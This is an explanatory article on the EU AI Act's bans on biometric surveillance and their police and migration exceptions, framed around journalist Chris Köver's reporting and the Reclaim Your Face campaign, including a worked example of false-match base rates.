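# Chris Köver on biometric surveillance bans and police exceptions in the EU AI Act

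## Chris Köver, netzpolitik.org and the biometric systems in dispute

Chris Köver is a journalist at netzpolitik.org, a Berlin news outlet that covers digital rights. She has reported since 2021 on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689; in German, KI-Verordnung). Article 5 of the Act lists banned uses of AI. Several involve systems that analyse people's faces and bodies, and some of these bans have exceptions, mainly for the police. Civil-liberties groups opposed the exceptions, but national governments wanted leeway for their police and migration authorities and got much of what they wanted.

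### The reporter and the outlet

*Chris KÖVER*, a speaker's profile from the Austrian conference European Forum Alpbach, lists Köver as senior editor for machine learning at netzpolitik.org. Köver also covers digital violence and violations of the privacy of marginalised groups, and co-hosts the outlet's podcast. Earlier, Köver founded the feminist periodical Missy Magazine and spent eight years building it up. *Alle Artikel von Chris Köver* is netzpolitik.org's index of Köver's work. On a page from around early 2022, one of the ten entries concerns the AI Act, and the others range from the Pegasus spyware affair in Hungary and Mexico to a planned EU directive on violence against women.

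Donations fund netzpolitik.org, which has no advertising or paywall. It openly takes sides. The donation appeal above *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden* (Rochel, 2026), an article by one of Köver's colleagues, asks readers to support "our fight" for fundamental rights and freedoms. Advertisers can't pressure the outlet, but its readers give money because they share its cause, and they are unlikely to complain when an article gives little consideration to the interior ministries' case. Readers can easily check the dates, prices and replies from authorities in Köver's reporting, but they have to look elsewhere for the best version of the governments' argument.

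Two pieces on biometrics and the AI Act certainly carry Köver's name. In the first, the October 2021 podcast episode *Ambitionierter Aufschlag für die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Fanta, Köver and Dinges), Alexander Fanta and Köver interviewed Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights (EDRi), an alliance of digital-rights groups, about a resolution that the European Parliament had just passed. The resolution was a non-binding text on police use of AI, separate from the AI Act, although the episode's title links the two. The second piece, *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), is Köver's report of 13 October 2026 on the face search engine PimEyes.

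Three further netzpolitik.org articles cover related topics: one from 2023 on whether the EU might ban face search engines, one from 2024 titled "So ist das nicht gedacht" ("That is not how it is meant"), and another from 2024 on a biometric database in the German government's security package. Köver links to the first two without naming an author, and a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, cites the third only by its web address. Because no byline is confirmed, their judgements should be attributed to the outlet rather than to Köver.

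The two signed pieces differ in how carefully they treat the claims they report. In the podcast, Jakubowska says that in Germany people going in and out of gay bars have had their faces used to identify and track them. Neither interviewer follows this up. She probably had Cologne in mind, where the evidence is weaker. According to *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023), a policy brief from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, Cologne had since 2018 put up cameras suited to biometric analysis close to surgeries, places of worship and venues popular with LGBTQI people. The brief describes what the cameras could do but does not say that anyone used them to identify people. The 2026 report is more careful than its headline. Köver writes that PimEyes "very probably" relies on the technology that the Act forbids, and that the German regulator would first have to settle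 whether the ban covers the company.

### How face recognition works

Facial recognition software first finds the face in a photograph and usually turns and scales it to a standard position. It then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Köver describes the template as a record of features such as the distances between eyes, nose and mouth, which conveys the idea, though most current systems no longer measure such distances directly. Instead, engineers train a neural network on very large collections of photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The template often has a few hundred entries, and hardly any of them corresponds to a visible facial feature.

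The system then compares two templates, a and b, by computing a similarity score s(a, b). It reports a match whenever s(a, b) ≥ t, where t is a threshold the operator chose beforehand. A match therefore means that the two faces are similar enough by the operator's standard. Raising the threshold reduces false matches with strangers but makes the system miss more photographs of the right person, and lowering it does the opposite, so no threshold eliminates both errors.

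Biometric systems differ in how many comparisons they run. When someone unlocks a phone by looking at it, the phone compares their face with one stored template. This is verification, or one-to-one matching. AlgorithmWatch points out that it is usually voluntary and that the comparison stays on the device. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares an unknown face with a whole collection, such as police photographs, to find out who the person is, and it can be done without their participation or knowledge.

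One-to-many matching also needs the collection to exist before the search begins. In *Das Durchsuchen von Internetbildern zur Gesichtserkennung*, a technical opinion on whether police could match faces against the internet without a database, Lewandowski (2025) explains that image search engines answer queries from an index they built earlier rather than searching the web "live". Much of the German legal argument over internet face searches depends on this point.

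The number of comparisons also explains why a system with a tiny error rate can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. The following figures are invented, for illustration only. Suppose that a comparison between two different people produces a false match once in a million times. For a phone lock that would be excellent. Now put the same software behind the cameras of a railway station, with a watch list of 1,000 wanted people. Every innocent traveller undergoes 1,000 comparisons, so the chance of at least one false match per traveller is

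1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

If 100,000 people pass through in a day, about 100 innocent travellers set off an alert. If 20 people in the crowd are on the list and the system catches 18 of them, the police receive about 118 alerts, of which about 85 per cent point to the wrong person. The manufacturer could still truthfully say that the system handles 99.9 per cent of innocent travellers correctly. Most alerts are wrong because wanted people are so rare in the crowd that even a very small share of everybody else outnumbers them.

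Doubling the watch list roughly doubles the false alerts, even if none of the added people ever use the station. At the same error rate, one web-scale search through a billion templates would return about 1,000 strangers. PimEyes shows its users a page of similar-looking faces, with links to where each picture appeared, and lets them decide which ones match.

Errors do not affect everyone equally, though the calculation assumes they do. Relatives look alike, and station light is poor. AlgorithmWatch adds that the training photographs for some systems included too few women and non-white people, so those systems recognise them less well. It also says that US police wrongly arrested several people, many of them people of colour, after a false match.

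But if better software cut the error rate in the example to a tenth, there would be only about 10 false alerts alongside the 18 correct ones, so most alerts would be right. An objection based only on false matches therefore gets weaker as the technology improves. Another objection applies even to a system that makes no mistakes. As AlgorithmWatch stresses, the system has to process the faces of everyone present to find one wanted person, including people with no connection to any crime.

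### The systems the Act deals with

Remote biometric identification is the widest of the Act's terms in this field. *Keine Überwachung durch KI*, a position paper from the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works, follows Article 3(41) in defining it as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Unlocking one's own phone falls outside this definition. Faces are the most familiar case, but software can also identify people by their voice or gait. Köver made this point to Jakubowska in the 2021 podcast, saying that "we're not just talking about facial recognition".

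In real-time identification, capture and comparison happen at once or with a short delay, which the Act includes so that nobody can get round the rules by waiting a moment before running the search. In one commercial example, a Southern Co-op supermarket in Britain used a system from the company Facewatch. According to AlgorithmWatch, the system made a biometric profile of each customer at the door, and staff could mark anyone as suspicious by whatever standard they liked. The system then passed the profile on to other Facewatch users in the area, so an incident in one shop could bar someone from another shop across London. In Germany, the state of Hesse began live identification around Frankfurt's main station in the summer of 2025, which the critical Bundestag paper likens to a dam bursting.

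Retrospective identification, which the Act calls "post-remote", means running the comparison later, on recorded material. In October 2026, Rochel reported a case from Ulm that seems to be of this kind. A police officer investigating pro-Palestinian activists allegedly used face recognition to identify people at a demonstration who had nothing to do with the investigation. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German organisation that brings civil-rights cases to court, considers this unlawful and accuses the police of fishing blindly.

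The Act gives no figure in minutes or hours for how long a delay may last before a search stops being "real-time", and the Bundestag paper criticises this boundary as unclear. By 2021, one manufacturer, Dallmeier, had sold video systems with a face recognition function to police in 19 German cities, according to AlgorithmWatch. The same camera can supply footage for an immediate search or one a month later, so the legal category depends on what the police do with the footage, not on the equipment.

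Emotion recognition software infers a person's feelings or intentions from biometric data, without needing to identify them. In the podcast, Jakubowska mentioned publicly funded attempts to build lie detectors, and Köver asked whether the research was meant for border control. Jakubowska said it was and named the project, iBorderCtrl, which tried to detect whether travellers entering the EU were lying. She said the method had no scientific basis and would be wrong at a border even if it had one. Köver called the project "a great example" of how such technology could spread in the EU "if we leave it entirely unregulated", and remarked that the dystopian cases people usually hear about come from the United States. This is one of the few recorded statements of Köver's own view, rather than a guest's, on the need for regulation.

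Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups by their bodily features, for instance by presumed ethnicity or religion. The Swiss Federal Railways, for example, planned to track travellers in more than 50 stations from autumn 2023 and sort them by height, age and sex, partly to help station shops target their advertising. They dropped the sorting after public protest, in which AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch took part. The same brief warns that software that purportedly reads character or sexual orientation from a face is based on very doubtful science, some of which has roots in eugenics.

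Untargeted scraping means collecting face images in bulk from the internet or surveillance footage to build or enlarge a face recognition database, before any search is run. Köver quotes the ban on this practice and comments that someone who didn't know better might think it referred to PimEyes.

Some systems fit none of these terms well. In 2023 Hamburg was preparing to test software that would analyse camera footage of Hansaplatz, a square near the main station, for hitting, kicking and falling, and alert officers. The software does not identify people or read emotions, but AlgorithmWatch counts it as part of the same development because automatic analysis removes the need for staff to watch the screens and so makes more cameras worth installing. Campaigners call much of this "biometric mass surveillance", meaning biometric monitoring of people in public spaces without individual suspicion.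 The Act instead regulates the separate techniques.

### From proposal to law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft restricted real-time identification by the police in public spaces but allowed exceptions. According to the university bulletin fireu-Newsletter, Parliament then proposed removing the exceptions and banning the practice altogether. Parliament adopted that position in June 2023, as part of what Aden, in *Künstliche Intelligenz menschenrechtlich einhegen*, describes as extensive amendments in the interest of fundamental rights. Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, negotiated the final text in a closed process called the trilogue and reached a political deal in December 2023. Parliament voted on the text on 13 March 2024. The same day, *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* (Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi,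 2024) called on member states to close its "surveillance loopholes". The Council approved the text on 21 May. In EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), published that month, the campaigners still expected the bans to apply from the end of the year. The Act entered into force a little later than they had assumed, on 1 August 2024. Its first provisions, including the bans, were due to apply from 2 February 2025, and Wendehorst (2024), writing for Austrian police and migration authorities, advised them to prepare early for that date.

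## The case for a complete ban and the Reclaim Your Face campaign

On 12 November 2020, five months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, twelve groups from the EDRi network launched Reclaim Your Face, a campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance. Several of them were already fighting such systems in their own countries. According to EDRi's *Campaign “Reclaim Your Face” calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020), the city of Como had tested face recognition for months without a clear legal basis, until Italy's data protection authority asked it to turn the system off.

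The Como case could equally be evidence that existing law worked. Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner responsible for digital policy, saw no need for further rules on biometrics. In EDRi's *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2020), the campaigners answered that regulators were playing "whack-a-mole" because they stopped one system only after it had scanned people, and then the next city installed another.

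By 2022 the campaigners had five demands for the AI Act, which they set out in Reclaim Your Face's *Our movement gathered in Brussels*. They wanted the ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces to bind companies and all public bodies as well as the police, to cover retrospective as well as real-time identification, and to have no exceptions. They also wanted the Act to stop discriminatory biometric categorisation and to deal with emotion recognition. Their ban would still let people use electronic passport gates.

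### Why the campaigners reject exceptions

Strangers in the street can see a person's face but usually can't identify them, so people can visit a clinic, a mosque or a gay bar without leaving a record. In Reclaim Your Face's open letter *Members of the European Parliament* (2022), 53 organisations wrote that remote identification destroys this anonymity and turns everyone in a public place into a suspect.

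The EU's data protection authorities took much the same view. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded to the Commission's draft in their *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, calling for a ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. The heads of both bodies said that remote identification there "means the end of anonymity in those places", in a statement that EFDPO, a federation of data protection officers, republished as *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI*.

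CDT Europe (2023), a digital-rights organisation, disputes governments' usual description of their exceptions as "targeted". A search is targeted when someone chooses whom to identify and enters that person's picture, as when an officer photographs a suspect and runs the photo straight away. A live camera can't work this way because it scans everyone. The police can reduce the intrusion by deleting the data of everyone who doesn't match, but passers-by can't check that they did.

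The campaigners also expect people to change their behaviour if they think a camera might identify them. Football Supporters Europe joined the coalition because it feared fans would stay away from marches and pre-match gatherings. The union federation UNI Europa worried that employers or police could identify the leaders of a picket from footage. The open letter cites protesters in Russia, Serbia and Hong Kong, but gives no figures on how many people stayed at home. The effect is plausible, and probably stronger for groups that already distrust the police, but examples from authoritarian states are weak evidence of its size in the EU.

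False matches and bias strengthen the case for a complete ban. The campaign cites the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where the police system wrongly flagged some 2,000 people as possible criminals, according to the BBC. But campaigners would still want a ban if the software improved. Amnesty International (2023) says "no fixes, technical or otherwise" could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights law.

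That position depends on the claim that safeguards such as a judge's approval, a list of permitted crimes and a time limit are legal restrictions on equipment that stays in place when the law changes. Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament (MEP), added in *Historic vote* (2023) that the police are always looking for many people under judicial warrants. If the law allows live searches for them, the police have a reason to leave the system on every day. Breyer also said governments use such exceptions as "instruction manuals" for new surveillance laws.

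### Reading emotions and sorting people

Face scans can at least find a wanted person, but emotion recognition may not detect what its makers promise. The lie detector iBorderCtrl, which researchers tested in Hungary, Latvia and Greece, analysed 38 "microgestures" during a webcam interview. If software can't tell from a traveller's face whether they are lying, it has no benefit that could justify the intrusion. The EDPB and EDPS wanted a ban on emotion recognition with narrow exceptions, such as some medical uses.

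Better science would weaken this argument, but not Jakubowska's wider objection to border lie detectors, which is that due process requires a procedure travellers can understand and contest.

Categorisation by gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation can do harm whether or not it is accurate. In a petition from early 2021, the digital-rights group Access Now and its partners wrote that much of this software sorts everyone into male or female. An airport system might therefore stop a trans passenger whose passport doesn't match the software's classification. The groups also warned that police in a country with anti-LGBT laws could use such software to find people to arrest, and a more accurate system would be more dangerous for that purpose. Roma and Sinti campaigners had a historical reason to object. In *Our voices have been heard*, Reclaim Your Face recalls that the Nazis used biometric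 data to persecute and murder Romani people.

### The petition

The campaign's main instrument was a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition asking the Commission to propose a law. The Commission registered it on 7 January 2021, and the organisers began collecting signatures on 17 February. They needed one million, with enough support in at least seven member states. According to EDRi's *ECI* (2021), a successful initiative obliges the Commission to meet the organisers and reply formally, but not to propose a law.

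More than 61,000 people had signed by October 2021 and more than 70,000 by May 2022. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) put the total at "almost 80 thousand" when the petition closed on 1 August 2022, about 8 per cent of the target. Nearly 30,000 of the signatures came from Germany. The organisers attributed the shortfall partly to their refusal, on principle, to use targeted advertising on social media. They said that only six of 90 initiatives had ever reached a million signatures, and that all six had used such advertising. EDRi's later figure of a "quarter of a million" supporters is a separate count.

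Because it missed the threshold, the campaign did not get a meeting or a formal reply. This mattered less because the Commission proposed the AI Act two months after collection began, which gave MEPs a bill to amend. The coalition, which grew to 76 organisations, lobbied them directly. By the campaign's count, in June 2022, 24 MEPs tabled amendments for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, and another 18 wanted a full ban on real-time identification only. Three MEPs, all from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), opposed any ban.

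Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the Act, said in 2021 that a ban was the wrong approach. A year later he backed all the campaign's demands except a ban on retrospective identification. His change of mind is better evidence of the campaign's influence than its quote from an unnamed insider, who called its petition the "most politically powerful ECI ever". But the campaign doesn't deserve all the credit, because the data protection authorities had called for a ban in the meantime, and Germany's new governing coalition had promised in November 2021 to rule out biometric recognition in public.

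### The 2021 resolution and Köver's interview

In the European Parliament's first big vote on the subject, on 6 October 2021, MEPs passed the resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021) by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. It asked the Commission to ban any biometric processing for law enforcement "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". The plenary rejected amendments from some EPP members to delete that demand, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*.

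The European Parliament was more cautious about banning face recognition. It asked for a permanent ban on recognising people in public by gait, voice and other features, but only for a moratorium on police systems that identify faces. The moratorium would last until the technology met standards on rights, bias and proven need, and would exempt the identification of crime victims. MEPs also wanted to stop police from using private face databases such as that of Clearview AI, a US company that had collected more than three billion pictures from the internet.

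Köver and Fanta's podcast with Chander and Jakubowska followed later that month. In its introduction, listeners heard that face recognition "should be banned", which is broader than what MEPs had asked for. Chander called the vote a "litmus test", because politicians' decisions on police technology show how much power they will give the state over people who can't refuse it. Much of what she said was about predictive policing, such as Dutch systems that scored children as possible future offenders.

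Köver asked where Parliament stood on biometric mass surveillance by means other than face recognition. Jakubowska replied that MEPs had explicitly called for a ban and had rightly put the burden of proof back on whoever wants to use such a system, who must first show that it won't unduly restrict people's rights. She gave the Commission credit for attempting the first comprehensive AI law, but thought it had treated AI too much like a consumer product.

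Köver cited the border lie detector as something "already happening" in the EU but did not say whether a ban should be complete. No bylined statement by Köver on that question has turned up. Neither interviewer put the police's case for exceptions to the guests, so listeners heard the argument for a ban but not how the guests would answer the most difficult objection to it.

### What Parliament wanted in 2023

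On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. That large majority was for the whole package. The biometric bans, as listed in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), covered:

- real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces, without exceptions;
- retrospective identification, except by law enforcement prosecuting serious crimes with a judge's authorisation;
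- biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics such as gender, ethnicity, religion or political orientation;
- emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education;
- untargeted scraping of face images.

The exception for retrospective identification was part of a bargain. According to Agence Europe, the EPP had obtained it in committee after failing to win exceptions for real-time searches. Shortly before the plenary vote, the group tabled those real-time exceptions again, for missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes, but Parliament rejected them. Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations with Tudorache, criticised the attempt: "It's better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face" (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*).

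In EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), Jakubowska welcomed the vote as the campaign's biggest achievement but regretted the exception for retrospective use. Jakubowska also found it incoherent to ban emotion recognition as pseudoscience in some sectors and allow it in others.

The campaigners also failed to win a ban on automated behavioural surveillance, which MEPs rejected by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions. This software looks for suspicious or unusual conduct without necessarily identifying anyone. France had just authorised it for the 2024 Paris Olympics, where supporters said it would spot abandoned packages and dangerous crowding without scanning faces. Hamburg's planned system for detecting hitting and kicking is another example. Even if governments had accepted Parliament's whole position, the Act would not have banned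 these systems outright.

### The abducted child

A complete ban is hardest to defend when a child has just disappeared. In June 2023 the EPP forced a separate vote on allowing live searches for missing people, including children. MEPs rejected the proposal by 300 votes to 268, according to The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023).

AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation concerned with missing children, had asked MEPs in a letter to keep the exception. It wrote that more than 250,000 children are reported missing in the EU each year, and that 76 per cent of abducted children who were found dead had been murdered within three hours. The first figure covers all missing-child reports, not only abductions, and the second covers only the children who died. Neither shows how many children would be saved by live face recognition, and the foundation cites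 no case in which the technology found a child. But if the police have only three hours, a search that starts the next day is too late.

The foundation also found it odd that Parliament's text allowed remote identification for crimes such as money laundering but not to save a missing child. The letter omits that this permission covered only retrospective searches. Tudorache defended the compromise by saying that police could still search recordings after a serious crime, with a judge's approval. That might be quick enough in a clear abduction if a judge is on call, but it helps less when a child has vanished and nobody yet knows whether there was a crime.

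EU law lets a state restrict a fundamental right only if the measure serves a legitimate aim, no milder measure would work, and the harm is not disproportionate to the benefit. Breyer responded to the missing-child example that the system must scan everyone "to look even for a single person", which is mass surveillance. EDRi, citing the EDPS, added that police routinely use such examples to justify near-permanent surveillance.

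Those replies work better against a permanent system with a long watch list than against a three-hour search for one child at a few stations. At the invented error rate used earlier, one false match per million comparisons, scanning 100,000 travellers for a single face would produce a false alert about one time in ten. The real rate might be higher, since Parliament noted in 2021 that many systems misidentify children more often. Still, the objection about errors largely doesn't apply to a search this narrow, and many people would accept a brief scan of their face to find the child.

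The campaigners then have to rely on their prediction that the exception would grow. They have a good argument for it. A three-hour search works only if cameras and software are already in place wherever a child might be taken, so even the narrowest exception requires a wide network. Once a city has paid for that network, the police will want to use it to find other people.

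## The exceptions governments won and what the final text permits

Governments argue that judges can keep the exceptions from growing. In the cases they cite, the police already know whom they are looking for and have little time. If an intelligence service warns that a named man plans to bomb a station tonight, the police may well have his photograph, and the station's cameras are already running. Under a complete ban, officers would have to watch the screens and try to spot him themselves. With an exception, a judge could approve a search for that man at certain stations for a few hours. The same reasoning applies to an abducted child or a murder suspect on the run.

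Supporters also argue that travellers whom police aren't looking for lose little. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, wants live face recognition at railway stations and said police would immediately delete photos that produce no match, according to Biometric Update's *Bavarian Interior Minister wants live facial recognition at German train stations*. These travellers would still be scanned, but a face template that exists for a second does less harm than a police record of someone's visit to a clinic.

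Using software to search recorded footage is even easier to defend, because detectives have long searched camera recordings by eye after a murder, and software only does this faster. In November 2022 the German government told the Council that EU law must not rule out retrospective identification, for instance when police evaluate evidence. Basic Thinking (2023) reported this from a document that the civil-rights group Digitalcourage had obtained, and called the government's position a breach of the coalition agreement.

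Stuttgarter Zeitung's *SPD kritisiert* (2026) reported that officials proposed remote biometric identification after an attack on Berlin's Pride event. The technology could have stopped the attacker only if the police already had that person on a watch list, which limits the terrorism argument for using it.

### The Council's demands and the deal

In December 2023, just after the political deal, netzpolitik.org published the changes the Council had sought in the trilogue. Maximilian Henning, not Köver, wrote the accompanying article, *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*. According to Henning, the document mixes Council demands with clauses the negotiators had already provisionally agreed and with compromises from the Commission.

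The governments wanted to allow live searches for 19 types of offence, including computer crime and trafficking in cultural goods. They would have allowed retrospective identification and required only that regulators be told about the systems. They would have banned emotion recognition only at work and in education. They also wanted the police to be able to sort people by race, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation if the characteristic was directly linked to a specific crime or threat. A note in the draft gave religiously and politically motivated crimes as examples.

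Henning, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that Tudorache supported these demands for a time and that Benifei resisted them. Parliament's side eventually replied with its own list, which contained more bans. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch told netzpolitik.org that the governments apparently wanted to promote some of the most foolish systems imaginable, but she conceded that the deal banned far more than the Commission's first draft.

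Parliament's negotiators emphasized that progress more. The European Parliament announced "safeguards and narrow exceptions" for biometric identification, with prior approval by a judge and "strictly defined lists of crime". Tudorache said the Act offered strong safeguards against public authorities abusing technology. Their description fits the final rules on live searches fairly well, but not those on searches of recorded footage.

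### Live searches

Parliament and the Council set out the final rules in the *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), the AI Act itself. Article 5(1)(h) bans the police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is "strictly necessary" for one of these purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
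- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- to find or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Annex II has 16 entries, including murder, rape, armed robbery, drug trafficking and environmental crime. It omits computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods, which the Council had wanted. In their motion *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (2026), Vogtschmidt, Bünger and other Left party members of the Bundestag object that mere suspicion of a criminal offence is enough for a live search. This overstates the exception because it leaves out the list and the four-year threshold.

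The missing-person clause is broader than what the Council had asked for in December 2023, which covered only victims of certain crimes. Parliament's summary of the deal was limited to the same victims. The final clause doesn't require the missing person to be in danger. It could therefore cover a woman whose violent partner reports her missing after she has left him, although a judge would still have to find the search proportionate.

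Under Article 5(5), police may carry out a search only if their member state has passed a law saying which of the purposes and offences it accepts, and it may accept fewer or none. Before using a system, the police must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. In an emergency they may register it afterwards, but they can't postpone the assessment, which the Council had wanted to allow.

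The police then need approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The approval must limit the search in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency the police may start at once and request approval within 24 hours; the Council had wanted 48. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The deadline applies only to the request, so a three-hour search may end before a judge learns of it.

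Article 5(2) allows the police to use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. Authorities may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on a match alone. The police must notify regulators of each use, and the Commission must publish annual figures without operational details.

The ban does not cover shops and other private operators, which fall under data protection law instead. Article 5(1)(h) also forbids only the use of live systems, so companies may still make and sell them.

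### Recorded footage

The Act classifies retrospective identification as "high-risk", meaning it is legal under certain conditions. Article 26(10) requires police searching for a suspect or a convicted person to request approval beforehand or within 48 hours. The approval can come from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review.

Police need no approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception is large because it covers a detective who has a burglar's face on a recording and wants a name, which is probably one of the most common reasons to use the software.

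The law also omits a limit to serious crimes that the negotiators had announced. In December 2023 Parliament said police would use retrospective identification only to find someone convicted or suspected of "a serious crime", but Article 26(10) refers simply to a criminal offence. Patrick Breyer's *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* objected to the missing limit before the final votes. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP who followed the negotiations for her group, said the exemption from court approval had not been part of the deal either. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reports that this exemption was in the Council's written version of 22 December.

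Article 26(10) still forbids untargeted police use with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person. Police must also document each search in the case file.

The 2026 amendments to the Act have delayed these duties. Europäisches Parlament und Rat (2026) describe the changes as targeted answers to problems in carrying out the Act. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, the obligations for high-risk systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Remote biometric identification is on that list, and Article 26 contains duties for the users of such systems, so the approval rule is delayed too. Until then, retrospective searches depend on national law and on the EU's data protection directive for the police, which allows biometric processing only where strictly necessary. The delay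 does not affect the conditions for live searches in Article 5.

### One recording, matched at different times

Suppose a station camera films a man at 6 p.m. on Monday. The police have his photograph and want to use software to search the footage for him. The table assumes that national law permits live searches for armed robbery and that the duties in Article 26(10) already apply.

| When the software compares the faces | The man is a suspect in an armed robbery | The man is a suspected shoplifter |
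|---|---|---|
| Monday, live | Legal with prior approval; in an emergency, police request it within 24 hours | Illegal |
| Monday, 30 seconds later | Same rules, because a short delay still counts as real-time | Illegal |
| Tuesday | Legal; police request approval beforehand or within 48 hours | Legal on the same terms |

If the police don't know who a robber or shoplifter is and later compare the recorded face with their own photo archive, they may not need approval.

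A search an hour after the recording is harder to classify. The Act refers only to a "significant delay". In guidelines from February 2025, which do not bind the courts, the Commission says a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place. At a busy station, that could take 20 minutes. The police could therefore come under the looser rules instead of the strict ones by waiting until the man's train has left.

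Searching recordings instead of live video does little to protect bystanders, since the software still scans their faces. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte disputes that retrospective matching is less intrusive and has recommended that Germany ban both live and retrospective matching. Recordings can even reveal more, because police can follow one person through weeks of footage. There is still a reason to treat live searches more strictly, because officers may stop someone within minutes of a live match, while with a recording they have time to notice that the software has picked the wrong person.

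### Emotions and categories

The governments got what they wanted on emotion recognition. Article 5(1)(f) bans it only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Border guards may therefore use a lie detector like iBorderCtrl, the project Köver discussed in the 2021 podcast, if other EU or national law allows it. The Act treats such tools as high-risk, so the manufacturer has to test and document their accuracy. A defender of the compromise could say that this requirement should stop a lie detector with no scientific basis, but unlike a ban, it depends on how strictly anyone examines the tests.

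Governments were less successful on categorisation. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The final text drops the Council's exception for characteristics linked to a crime. But gender isn't on the list, so an airport system that sorts passengers into men and women falls outside the ban.

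The clause ends by exempting the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". This could mean only that the police may sort pictures they already have, for example by hair or eye colour, the examples given in the Act's explanatory recitals. It could also mean that the ban doesn't bind the police at all. The recitals' examples and the ban's purpose support the narrower reading, but a government could use the wording to argue for the broader one.

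### Borders, migration and national security

Migration authorities have more freedom than the police, partly because the live-identification ban covers only law enforcement. The Act defines law enforcement as preventing and prosecuting crime and protecting public security, which does not include checking whether someone has a residence permit. The recitals also exclude border control areas from the publicly accessible spaces where the ban applies. Rather than banning systems that identify people for migration, asylum or border control, the Act classifies them as high-risk, except those that only verify travel documents.

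Authorities must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but police and migration systems go into a section that is open to regulators and closed to the public, including journalists and asylum seekers' lawyers. This secrecy may stop smugglers from learning which checks to avoid, but it also makes it harder for people to find out that software contributed to a decision against them. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report on AI in European policing and border control, criticises the EU for building its infrastructure for security AI "away from the public eye".

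The Act also relaxes a safeguard against false matches. Normally, two trained people must separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Article 14(5) lets police, border, migration and asylum authorities skip this check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This would save staff and time at borders where officials process thousands of travellers an hour, but it also removes a second official who might notice that the software has confused a traveller with someone else. The document Henning published already marks the clause as a draft agreement, so Parliament's negotiators can't blame it on a last-minute Council demand.

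Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. Vogtschmidt and colleagues point out that the Act places no limits on biometric identification by such systems. Its drafters had limited room to set any, because the EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state. But if the police use the same system to look for robbers, the Act applies to that search, because the system is no longer used exclusively for national security. The boundary is least clear for terrorism, which is both a crime in Annex II and a threat to national security.

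### The critics' verdicts

No signed article by Köver assessing the police and migration exceptions has turned up. In the October 2026 report on PimEyes, Köver discusses the separate ban on scraping, which Parliament had pushed for especially hard, and notes that the member states and the Commission accepted it.

The campaign group EDRi called the Act "disappointingly full of holes", though it saw "silver linings" in new opportunities to oppose surveillance. Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi of AlgorithmWatch acknowledged that the Act took basic steps to protect fundamental rights but found "glaring loopholes" that threatened its purpose.

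The negotiators defended the exceptions as narrow and controlled by a judge. That defence is reasonable for live searches, although an independent authority can take the judge's place. It fails for recorded footage because Article 26(10) does not limit searches to a list of crimes and lets police identify an unknown suspect without approval.

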